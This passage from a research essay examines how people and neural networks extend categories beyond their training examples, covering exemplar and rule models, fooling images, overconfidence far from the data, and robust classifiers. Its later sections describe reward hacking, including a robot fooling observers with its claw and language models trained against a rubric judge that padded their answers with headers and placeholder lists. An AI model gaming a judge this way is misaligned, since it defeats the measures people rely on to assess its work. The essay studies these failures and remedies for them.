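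In *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, Conaway and Kurtz (2016) used squares that varied in size and shade to test whether people follow the rule or the nearest example. Thirty students learned to sort six squares, which covered three of the four combinations of size and shade. They then sorted nine new squares that had the missing combination. Twenty students put most of these in the category with the nearer examples. Nine put at least six in the other category, and one student fell in between. The two groups had learned the training squares equally well. In two repeats of the experiment, 8 of 30 students and 14 of 31 chose the category with the more distant examples.

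These students were probably not guessing. In one of the repeats, they also sorted squares even farther from the training examples, and their answers were consistent. In the other repeat, students rated how similar the new squares were to the training squares. Of the 14 who chose the more distant category, only 2 rated the new squares as more similar to that category's squares than to the other's. Overall, the 14 students' ratings favored the category they had not chosen. This difference was significant on a rank-based test but not on a t-test, which one unusual student strongly affected. An agent that sorted squares by a perfect copy of these similarity ratings would still misclassify some by the students' standards.

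A rule does not necessarily produce people's answers either. In the burrito version, the rule "reject rolls that are short and thick" fits every training example but accepts the long, thin roll. Only a more complicated rule about matching length and thickness rejects it. RULEX, which tries simple rules first, would therefore tend to accept the roll, as would a comparison with the nearest examples.

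Conaway and Kurtz favor a different model, a neural network called DIVA. It compresses each item into a short internal code, then reconstructs the item's features separately for each category. It assigns the item to the category with the more accurate reconstruction. When DIVA extended the pattern, its internal code held only one dimension, such as size. It had learned to reconstruct shade as rising with size for one category and falling with size for the other. The same network could reach either answer, depending on its random starting weights and the training order.

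A 2022 reply reported new versions of the experiment and compared more models. Neither an exemplar model alone nor a mixture of simple rules could account for the results across all the test regions. A model in which some people used simple rules and others used stored examples explained the results best, and DIVA did considerably worse.

In that account, the people who used stored examples also kept learning during the test. Their own answers became new examples, even though nobody told them whether they were right. If someone happens to reject the first long, thin roll, that roll becomes the nearest example for the next one, so a near-random first answer can lead to a firm category.

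An agent that learned in this way could widen a narrow boundary around known examples by adding its own. Suppose it accepts any burrito with an absolute score of at least 0.5 and stores it as another accepted example. Starting from burritos of 6, 7 and 8 inches with a sensitivity of 1, the longest it can make is about 9.1 inches. Storing that one raises the limit to 10.2 inches. By repeating this, it could reach 20 inches with its eleventh burrito, each only about an inch longer than the last. The boundary limits the agent only if a person rather than the agent decides which burritos to accept.

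### How far people continue a curve

A choice between two labels shows only which way a person extends a pattern, while a numerical prediction also shows how far. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked 108 students to learn how the dose of an unknown substance affected arousal. Doses ran from 0 to 100 and arousal from 0 to 250, both shown as bars on a screen. The 200 training trials covered only doses from 30 to 70. Afterward, the students predicted arousal for new doses across the whole range.

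A third of the students learned a straight line, a third learned a rising curve that gradually flattened, and a third learned an arch:

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

Inside the training range, predictions for new doses were off by an average of only 3.2 points. Outside it, almost everyone continued in the right direction but made consistent errors. In the arch-shaped relationship, arousal never fell below about 177 in training, but the correct value at doses of 0 and 100 is about 2. The students who continued the arch on both sides predicted averages of 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. Those who learned the straight line guessed too low at both ends. If the students had learned the formula, they should have been as accurate outside the training range as inside it.

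DeLosh and colleagues compared these predictions with four models. The rule models learned an equation, and for the arch one of them followed the true curve all the way down, unlike the students. A model that only recalled stored answers barely went beyond the values it had seen. The best match was a hybrid called EXAM. It finds the stored dose Xᵢ that is most similar to the new dose x and recalls the arousal Yᵢ that went with it. It then continues from there along the slope between the neighboring examples:

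y = Yᵢ + (x − Xᵢ) · (Yᵢ₊₁ − Yᵢ₋₁) / (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁)

At the edge of the training range, one neighbor is missing, so EXAM uses the slope between the last two examples. If these are doses of 65 and 70, with arousal of about 191 and 177, the slope is about −2.9 points per unit of dose, and EXAM predicts about 89 for a dose of 100. That is much closer to the students' 81 than to the correct value of 2. However, EXAM matched the low guesses on the straight line only with settings chosen for that group, and it matched that group less well at low doses.

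EXAM stores examples during training and works out a trend only when a new case requires one. A person who learned this way would have no rule to report until someone asked about an extreme dose.

Even when people extrapolate a trend in the right direction, their predictions can mislead a planner about how far to go. An agent that learned the straight-line continuation and wanted to lower arousal to 100 would choose a dose of about 96. On the true arch-shaped curve, a dose of about 86 would reach that target, and a dose of 96 would lower arousal to about 34.

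The students also differed in ways that the averages do not show. Of the 36 who learned the arch, 29 continued it on both sides and 5 continued it only at low doses. The other 2 did not continue it at all and kept giving answers they had learned in training. These differences had not appeared in their training performance or in their answers about new doses between 30 and 70.

DeLosh and colleagues also tested 24 people who were told only to learn each pair of values, with no mention of a relationship between them. The pairs now linked a plant hormone to plant height. These participants continued the arch almost exactly as the first group had, so people seem to extend a trend without being told to look for one.

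Some students saw 8 different doses many times and others saw 50 different doses a few times each, but this had no reliable effect on how they extended the curve. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* discusses other experiments which suggest that people memorize examples when they are sparse and find the underlying function when they are dense. If so, eight evenly spaced doses were already dense enough for students to find the function. Either way, adding more doses from the same range did not make the students' predictions for extreme doses more accurate.

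### Different learners, same examples

Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, looked at each student's answers instead of averages. They taught 227 students to sort drawings of rockets from two planets. The wings, nose, porthole and tail each came in two kinds, and no single feature sorted all nine training rockets correctly. The students then sorted seven new rockets, which allows 128 sets of answers.

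Among the students who had learned the training rockets best, three sets of answers to the seven new rockets stood out. One fit a strategy of following a single feature and memorizing the exceptions. Another fit the same strategy with a different feature, and the third fit similarity to the stored rockets. The two rule-based sets agreed on only three of the new rockets. RULEX predicted the rule-based answers but too few of the similarity-based ones, and ALCOVE, the exemplar network, did the reverse. Yet each model explained about 99% of the variance in the students' average answers. A model can therefore predict a group's average almost perfectly and still be wrong about the strategies many of its members use.

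Defenders of exemplar models later showed that these differences do not require different kinds of memory. They trained 1,000 copies of ALCOVE on the same nine rockets, each in a different random order. The order alone led the copies to weight different features, and the resulting mix explained 84% of the variance in how often students gave each set of answers. Two identical agents could therefore disagree about a new case because they saw the same examples in different orders.

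The order of examples also affects what some people learn. Herzog and Goldwater describe an earlier experiment in which participants could learn categories from color patterns or from a rule about spatial relations. People who tended to look for rules found the spatial rule when examples of the same category usually came in a row, but learned the color patterns when the categories alternated more often. People who tended to memorize examples learned the color patterns with either order.

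These tendencies partly carry over from one task to another. In the V-shaped prediction task by McDaniel and colleagues, some people continued the V beyond the training range. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* reports that these people were less likely to rely on superficial resemblance in a later category task. They also did better on a new task after learning an abstract category.

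Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tasks that distinguish following a rule from following the nearest example. In one, taken from Little and McDaniel's *Individual differences in category learning* (2014), participants learned that made-up words such as "lonsink" named either animals or plants. All the animal names ended in "k" and all the plant names in "t". The test then included words like "lonsint", which looks like a known animal name but has the plant ending. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 20 consistently used the last letter.

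The V-shaped task also showed that people who look for rules can find different ones. Of the 71 people who learned the task well enough to be included in the analysis, 28 had found a rule. Sixteen continued the V, and 12 continued a zigzag that changed direction every 20 units. The experimenters had used the V, but training covered inputs from 81 to 119, where both rules give the same answers, so the training data didn't make either rule more correct. For an input of 140, the V gives about 98 and the zigzag gives about 10. The other 43 people gave fairly flat predictions, mostly near the outputs they had seen in training, which ranged from about 12 to 51.

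The tendency to look for rules was only moderately consistent across tasks. Results on the V-shaped task correlated at 0.40 with those on a shape-sorting task and at 0.32 with those on the word task. A task about food allergies fit the pattern poorly, and its correlation with the word task was −0.06. Knowing how someone extended one category would therefore give an agent only a weak clue about how that person would extend another.

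People who memorize do not simply have less mental capacity. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* reports a link between looking for rules and working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, but Herzog and Goldwater found almost none, with a correlation of 0.03 between the two general measures.

### Which answer did people intend?

Some people who memorize examples have looked for a rule and failed, so memorizing does not necessarily mean that they have a different category in mind from people who find a rule. When Herzog and Goldwater asked some participants about this, 39 of 44 on the shape task said they had tried to find a rule, but only 22 had found one. On the word task, 31 of 44 had tried and 12 had succeeded.

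The intended category depends on what a person would accept *on reflection*. Someone who called "lonsint" an animal might change that answer after hearing about the last letters. These experiments recorded answers before any such explanation, so people may disagree less after thinking it over than the results suggest. But reflection would not resolve every case. Someone who had found the V and someone who had found the zigzag could compare what they found and still have no evidence for choosing between them.

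The examples alone therefore do not determine a single intended category for extreme cases. An agent that stores examples would agree with some of these people, and an agent that learns a rule would agree with others. Making an agent more accurate on the training range would not help it choose between these categories, because the people who disagreed were already accurate there.

The person who set the task may still know the answer, as with the rejected 12-inch roll. The experimenters knew they had used a V, and a single prediction from them for an input of 140 would have revealed it. Other people who had seen only the same training examples could not have settled the question.

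In cases like these, training a reward model on many people's answers can make disagreement between people look like mild doubt. In Conaway and Kurtz's first experiment, 30% of students put most of the new squares in the more distant category. A model trained on everyone's answers might give that category a score of around 0.3, even though most students answered consistently and belonged to one of two opposing groups. A planner that treats 0.3 as weak evidence against an item would ignore the large minority who clearly accepted it. Concept extrapolation would preserve that information, because it keeps both versions of the category and tries to determine which one applies.

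### From rectangles to real tasks

The test items in these experiments are much simpler than anything a planner would make. The rectangles and squares varied on two dimensions, the doses varied on one, and participants could see all the relevant differences. None of the experiments included a hidden feature that never varied in training, such as a toxin.

More features leave much more room for disagreement. After nine training rockets with four two-valued features, only seven new rockets remained, so there were 128 ways to classify them. With ten such features, 1,015 would remain, and the number of ways to classify them would have more than 300 digits. People would consider only a tiny fraction of these, but they would have many more rules and similarities to choose from.

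The type of item may also affect how people learn. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reviews evidence that people use rules when items are easy to confuse and stored examples when items are distinct. It contrasts simple items, such as lines of different lengths, with complex ones, such as words and objects. Experiments with nearly identical rectangles may therefore overstate how often people would extend a rule to real burritos, which differ in many noticeable ways.

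Participants also had little reason to care about the answers, since mislabeling a rectangle harmed nobody. Those who sorted squares had to choose one of two categories even if neither seemed right, whereas a cook who wasn't sure about a strange burrito could decline to serve it.

People bring knowledge to real tasks that these experiments deliberately left out. Most people have never seen a burrito poisoned with ricin, but they would agree at once that it is unsafe. Two people who disagree about a gray square may therefore agree about many extreme burritos. Their agreement comes from what they already know about food and poison, which an agent that has only the ten original examples lacks.

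## What search finds in the categories of neural networks

A neural network that has to classify burritos from ten examples can usually draw on earlier training as well. A language model's training text includes material on ricin and botulinum toxin, and an image classifier may have trained on a million labeled photographs. With that background, a network could reject a poisoned burrito even if it fits every example in the instructions. Whether a designer can rely on this depends on how networks classify unfamiliar items and on what a planner finds when it searches for high scores.

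### A test for rules and examples

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts an experiment from psychology to test whether a learning system follows a rule or compares new items with stored examples. In the paper's illustration, "dax" means a green object and "fep" a purple one, whatever the shape. The learner trains on one of three sets of objects and then must name a green circle.

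| Training set | Objects | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

Under cue conflict, color and shape predict the names equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. Partial exposure adds a purple diamond, which is a fep. Feps now come in both shapes, so a rule learner ignores shape and names the green circle by its color. The purple diamond doesn't help an exemplar learner, because it shares neither color nor shape with the green circle. The circle still matches a dax in color and a fep in shape.

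The exemplar score is accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure. Zero-shot accuracy is the baseline because it shows whether the learner can handle a new shape at all. Suppose an exemplar model has one example of each object, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by e^−1. For the green circle, its relative score for "dax" is 0.73 after zero-shot training but 0.42 after partial exposure, because the model has then seen a similar object, the purple circle, labeled "fep". A rule learner gives the same answer both times.

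Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the score on points in a plane, using systems whose behavior they already understood. Linear classifiers scored zero, as rule learners should. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and the smallest was the most rule-like.

Networks trained on text and photographs leaned toward exemplar learning. One network learned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews that did. When the word appeared only in training reviews of one sentiment, accuracy on "film" reviews of the other sentiment fell to 30.1%. An exemplar learner that weighted both features equally would get about half of these right, so exemplar learning can't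 explain the whole drop. In the cue-conflict test, the network classified reviews by sentiment only 19.7% of the time, so the word was evidently easier to learn.

Removing blond women from the training set raised a network's accuracy on blond men from 60.2% to 75.1%. The network learned to label photographs of faces as male or not, with hair color as the irrelevant feature.

A designer who collects rejected burritos could run into the same problem. Suppose all the training burritos, good and bad, are wrapped in paper, and the designer then adds rejected ones wrapped in foil. A rule learner would ignore the wrapping, but an exemplar-leaning network would become less likely to accept a good burrito in foil, even though the new examples were all correctly labeled.

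### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn from examples during training, which changes their weights (the numbers that determine their output), or from examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test both ways on small transformers trained on artificial data. The transformers followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in training, but when the examples were in the prompt, they split their answers evenly between the two names, as an exemplar learner would.

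Networks of the same kind can also generalize differently depending on their size and training data. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when it learned from examples in its prompt, while one with a billion weights behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to look for rules from the rule-like structure of language. In support of this, a small transformer trained on tasks that required rules then applied rules to new examples in its prompt.

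Later language models can learn more flexibly from the prompt than from further training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as that a certain person directed a certain film. After further training on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never picked the right name from the description alone, but it was nearly always right when the same sentences were in its prompt. Neither method worked well when the model was given only the larger category that a category belonged to and had to infer the rest.

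A reward model learns from its examples through its weights, while a judge model often reads its criteria and examples in a prompt, so the same ten burritos could give the two systems different learned categories. Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of learning by putting the training documents in a model's prompt, having it work out their implications, and adding those implications to the training data.

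Small differences in presentation also change how a model extends a category. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude on ambiguous categories of colored shapes in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025). The models usually generalized by shape more than by color, and this preference was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. Mentioning color first in a description made them rely less on shape. When the examples were written descriptions of a single category, Claude and GPT-4o did not apply the category's name to anything that matched in only one feature. This is the caution Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept, but it disappeared when the task offered two categories to choose from.

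A designer also can't assume that a model will apply its background knowledge to the examples. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) finds that examples can interfere with a model's recall of what it already knows. When models had to work out a relationship from examples alone, they got every case right after five examples if the relationship was directly observable, but about 15% right after 20 examples if it involved combining hidden quantities. A burrito's safety depends on something hidden, so adding more pictures of safe burritos may not be enough for a model to learn the rule.

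Stating the rule in training prompts can also make a model worse at learning from examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes training a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to learn from pictured examples. Training improved its scores by 17 to 22 points when the prompts left out the rule, but by only about 12 when they stated it. The model trained with stated rules relied less on the examples, so it did worse on tasks that gave it only examples.

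### Do networks agree with people?

Some networks resemble people in how they learn categories. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a network trained on tasks generated by language models. Prototype and exemplar models fit its answers equally well at first, but exemplar models fit better as it gained experience, as also happens with people. For ordinary items, the choice between prototypes and exemplars makes little difference. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted everyday objects using a language model's internal representations. Sorting was 91% accurate when each object was compared with prototypes and 87% accurate when it was compared with stored examples.

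Differences are larger for unfamiliar items. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five vision-language models a picture of an object with a made-up name, then a distorted version of it. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether the two could share a name, and 30 people answered the same question. People and models largely agreed about which distortions mattered. Removing parts or changing the shape lowered the ratings far more than changing the color did. Each model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.7 to 0.9.

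But the models' ratings were much too high. Halfway through the series of distortions, people's average rating had fallen below 3 for objects with missing parts or altered shapes, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. A planner that looked for the highest rating might do reasonably well with such a model, because the least distorted objects score highest, but one that accepted anything rated 4 or more would accept many objects that people reject.

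Even the ranking became unreliable when the second picture showed a completely different object. In 30% of these cases, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, gave a rating of 6, which meant agreement that the two could share a name. All five models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the size of these errors may be out of date. But the gap between people and models has not closed in general. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports clear differences in both kind and degree between the generalizations that people and models naturally make.

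Rule-like answers are also weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that pure exemplar models can mimic a learner that starts with abstractions. In November 2026, *LECAT* still described the way language models learn to generalize categories as underexplored.

### Pictures of nothing that score 99%

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that scored highly on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits or everyday objects. Their program made random changes to images and kept the highest-scoring version for each category. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures, but within 50 rounds the digit network assigned 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits.

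The object network, AlexNet, sorted images into 1,000 categories. When the program could change each pixel separately, it produced mostly visual static. AlexNet's median confidence in these images was 21.6%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. When the program built images from regular patterns, median confidence rose to 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs.

Many of these images contained a feature that distinguished the category from other categories. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange against the blue of water. Repeating a feature often raised the score a little, so the search filled images with copies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image could score highly with only the features that set its category apart, without everything else a typical member has. People similarly caricature a category when they learn it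 by contrast with others, but their caricatures are still recognizable.

High-scoring fakes were harder to find for cats and dogs. The 1,000 categories included many breeds, so an image had to score high for one breed and low for its close relatives. Competition between breeds may explain the lower scores, but so may the larger number of cat and dog photographs in the training set. If competition is the reason, adding categories for wraps, enchiladas and spring rolls would make a burrito recognizer harder to fool.

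Averaging the scores of several networks gave only partial protection. After 4,000 rounds of search for images with a high average score across three different networks, median confidence was 65.2%, and images for 231 of the 1,000 categories scored at least 90%. The three networks had learned from the same photographs, so they may have shared many of their mistakes. An agent that asks a person only when its versions of a category disagree would likewise not ask about mistakes that all the versions share.

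Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate category. This cut the object network's median confidence in a new round of fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the digit network still classified new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

The retrained object network apparently learned to recognize the style of the software as well as the tricks, which makes its success less reassuring. People had used similar software to breed patterned images that did look like real objects, and the network put 64% of these in the new "fooling" category, though it had not been trained on them. A robot's success classifier that takes its negative examples from the robot's failures could likewise learn to reject anything that looks like the robot's work.

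Greater accuracy has not ended the problem. AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, and current systems are far more accurate. But in 2026, robots trained on Robometer's scores still learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

### Far from the data, confidence can rise or fall

Two results about unfamiliar inputs seem to contradict each other. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common kind of network becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions usually move toward a constant, cautious value as inputs become less familiar.

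The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an input's values by a larger and larger number eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each category's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top category and the others keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, unless two categories have exactly the same rates of change, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

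Far from the data, then, a ReLU network behaves like the rule "longer than 5 inches", whatever its style of generalization closer in.

Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite for networks that, like an exemplar model, add up Gaussian similarities to stored points. These networks use the exponential ratio, which earlier gave the 20-inch burrito a score of 0.50. For the six rolls in the running example, with a sensitivity of 1, their formula implies that anything more than 2.4 inches from every example must score between 0.49 and 0.51. That includes every roll longer than 10.4 inches.

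Kang and colleagues measured how ordinary networks respond to blurred, noisy or redrawn images and to unfamiliar text. Across eight datasets, the predictions generally moved toward the best single prediction that could be made without the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

This happens because each layer multiplies its input by weights fitted to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar image usually matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which together produce something close to the best single answer.

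Both results can be true because one is about distance and the other is about how well an input matches the weights. Take a ReLU network with two categories and no added constants, so that doubling every pixel value doubles the log-odds. Suppose a familiar image has log-odds of 5 (99.3% confidence) and an equally bright, unfamiliar image has log-odds of 0.05 (51% confidence). At ordinary brightness, the network's confidence on the unfamiliar image is low, as Kang and colleagues observed. If that image could be made 200 times brighter, its log-odds would be 10 and the network's confidence would be 99.995%, as the theorem predicts. Added constants delay this effect but can't prevent it, because they stay the same size while everything else grows.

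Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. A planner that makes burritos may be less constrained, since it can keep making them longer or saltier.

A search can also find inputs that get high confidence without having extreme values. Most strange inputs get a cautious answer, but a planner searching for high scores will favor the exceptions. When Kang and colleagues tested images altered to fool a digit classifier, the network's internal signals grew instead of shrinking, and its predictions moved away from the cautious constant. They suggest that the search had found inputs that matched the network's weights unusually well. The fooling images, whose pixels all stayed within the normal range, may have produced high confidence in the same way.

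Some exceptions arise without any search. Adding one kind of speckled noise to photographs of faces raised an age-estimating network's predictions, and more noise moved them further from the constant. Kang and colleagues think the network may have treated rough texture as wrinkles.

### Making caution the default

If a network falls back on a constant output, a designer can try to make that output a safe choice. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten categories in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned nothing. Any given label is right for one image in ten, so choosing it every time would earn an average of (1 − 9 × 4)/10, or −3.5 points. A network trained to predict the points for each choice should therefore decline when it falls back on these averages, and it did decline more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier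 trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining had never been the best answer for a training image.

This could work well for a cook that occasionally comes across a strange ingredient. It protects less well against a planner, because the ingredient with the highest predicted points is the least likely to have triggered the default.

Another approach is to add a category for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra category prevents the runaway confidence in Hein's theorem. In a ReLU network, the extra category eventually dominates all the original ones as an input moves away from the data. It plays the same role as the constant k, which stood for "neither" in the burrito calculations, and it also leaves open how far from the data it should take over.

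Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give every category the same score on images of random noise. The networks learned this but remained very confident about images only slightly different from the noise. The researchers then searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, and in some cases on images designed to fool the classifier. As with the robots' success classifiers, negative examples found by search were more useful.

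### Classifiers that measure similarity

A network that adds up similarities to stored points behaves correctly far from the data, so a designer might expect such classifiers to withstand a search. Researchers have mostly tested them against *adversarial examples*, ordinary inputs with small changes that lead to a wrong answer, which are a narrower threat than a planner that can produce any instance.

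*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) introduced a classifier that compares a network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on stored training images. It gave more reliable confidence estimates on adversarial examples than an ordinary network did, and it withstood the attacks its designers tailored to it. But *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) reported a stronger attack that fooled the classifier with small changes to the image.

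The weakness probably lay in the measure of similarity. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reviews theoretical reasons to expect nearest-neighbor classifiers to resist small changes. But this classifier measured distance between internal activities, and a small change to an image can cause a large change in those. Storing examples helped only after training had made the features more robust. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) describes a version built on a network trained on adversarial examples. For digits, robustness to a standard attack improved by 68.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images dropped by 0.9%. For small color photographs, robustness improved by 50.4% and accuracy dropped by 13.3%.

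Prototype classifiers provide a cleaner comparison. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues tested three of them in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). All three assign an item to the category of its nearest prototype. Two were about as robust as the best neural networks of the time. The third, which also learned its own measure of distance, was less robust than every other model in the comparison. Using more prototypes per category generally improved robustness.

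The difference suggests that how a classifier measures similarity can matter more than whether it stores examples, prototypes or a rule. A classifier that learns which differences matter is more accurate on ordinary items, but a search can exploit the differences it learns to ignore, as with the toxin. This is only indirect evidence about the styles of generalization in the dax test, because Dasgupta and colleagues did not attack their networks and Saralajew and colleagues did not run the dax test.

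Robustness has lasted longer where researchers could prove it. If p is the prototype nearest to an item x, and q is the nearest prototype of another category, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary between them is

(d(x, q)² − d(x, p)²) / (2 · d(p, q))

No change smaller than this can move x across that boundary. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) used calculations of this kind to set a record for guaranteed robustness on handwritten digits among methods whose guarantees don't rely on random sampling. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) puts the improvement over Saralajew's classifier at about 6% and extends the approach to deep networks.

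A prototype classifier can be guaranteed against small changes and still be a poor target for a planner. With prototypes at 7 and 3 inches, the formula gives a margin of 2 inches for a 7-inch burrito and 15 inches for a 20-inch one. The 20-inch burrito therefore has the stronger guarantee, although nobody has checked whether it is a burrito. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) notes that such guarantees cover only inputs near test images, not inputs made from scratch.

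### Models that can tell when nothing fits

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images work because a classifier learns only what separates categories. A generative model also learns how likely each kind of image is, so it could in principle assign a low probability to fooling images because they resemble nothing in its training data. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well enough on large photographs.

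Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tried the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a separate generative model for each digit and classified each new image by which model best accounted for it. They then tested the classifier with many attacks, including one designed for it. Most of the altered images that fooled the classifier had visibly moved toward the boundary where people would also start to see a different digit.

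According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this classifier's formula also includes a constant that pushes the scores for all digits toward equality when an image is unrecognizable, which indicates that no digit fits. The review notes that the method would be hard to scale because it needs a model for every category and a separate search for every image. Hein and colleagues cite findings that some generative models assign high probability to images from outside the category they are supposed to describe.

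### When people see the change too

Ordinary classifiers can also become better targets for search if they are trained on adversarial examples. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) trained a classifier this way and searched for images that maximized its score for a chosen category. The search produced realistic pictures, even though the classifier had not been trained to generate images. The same kind of search on AlexNet had produced static and repeated patterns.

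The search had therefore changed what a person would see as well as the classifier's output. The digits of Schott and colleagues also support this, because the changes that fooled their classifier made sense to people. Realistic pictures and visible changes suggest that robust training brings a network's errors closer to human ones, although an experiment that showed viewers the images and measured how often their answers changed would be more direct evidence.

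This helps a planner avoid one kind of mistake, because maximizing a robust classifier's score for "burrito" should produce something that people would also recognize as a burrito. Robustness would not help with the robot that held its claw in front of the camera, since the people watching were fooled too, or with ricin, which does not show in a photograph.

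## Do written criteria hold up under training?

A written rule such as "contains no ricin" covers a danger that a photograph can't show, but a planner will still search for whatever the judge accepts. Training a language model against a rubric directly tests whether written criteria keep their meaning under that kind of search, and several groups ran such tests in 2026.

### One score rises while the other falls

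In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Every 20 training steps, the researchers gave the model new questions with different rubrics. Both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much to run, graded the answers. Sonnet's grades supplied the gold score.

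For the largest model, scores from both the training judge and the stronger judge rose at first. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell by about three points, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

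A gap alone would prove little, because one judge may simply be stricter. Let q(t) be the true quality of the answers at step t, and suppose each judge has a fixed bias, a for the training judge and b for the stronger one. Their scores are then

q(t) + a and q(t) + b

Between any two steps, both scores change by the same amount as q(t). With a = 30 and b = −10, the curves are 40 points apart but rise and fall together. A constant bias in either judge therefore can't make one curve rise while the other falls.

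A bias in the stronger judge could lower its score as training changes the model's answers. For example, if it penalized length too heavily and training made the answers longer, its score would fall even if the answers were improving. The researchers acknowledge this, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. On 41.5% of the medical criteria, the training judge gave credit and the stronger judge did not, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. Quality therefore probably did decline, although some of the decline in science may come from answers that the limit cut short.

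### Removing criteria at random

As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* changes the rubric at every training step. It drops a random share f of the criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. Training compares 16 answers to the same question, so all 16 are scored on the same reduced rubric. Tests use the full rubric.

Random removal doesn't change which answers have the highest average score, but it makes some rewards less reliable than others. Suppose one answer beats the rest of its group by 4 points because it alone meets a criterion worth 4. Another also leads by 4 points, but because it meets four criteria worth 1 each. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2 points. If each criterion has an independent chance f of removal, the variance of an answer's lead is

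f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ² · δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's result on it exceeds the group's average. Taking each δ as 1, the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in sixteen.

A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem "well organized", should therefore spread more slowly than broad improvement. The researchers offer this as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of its results. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

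| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing half the criteria slowed the decline in the science score but did not stop it. The score fell 16.4 points by step 600 instead of 21.5, about a quarter less. Removing 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered.

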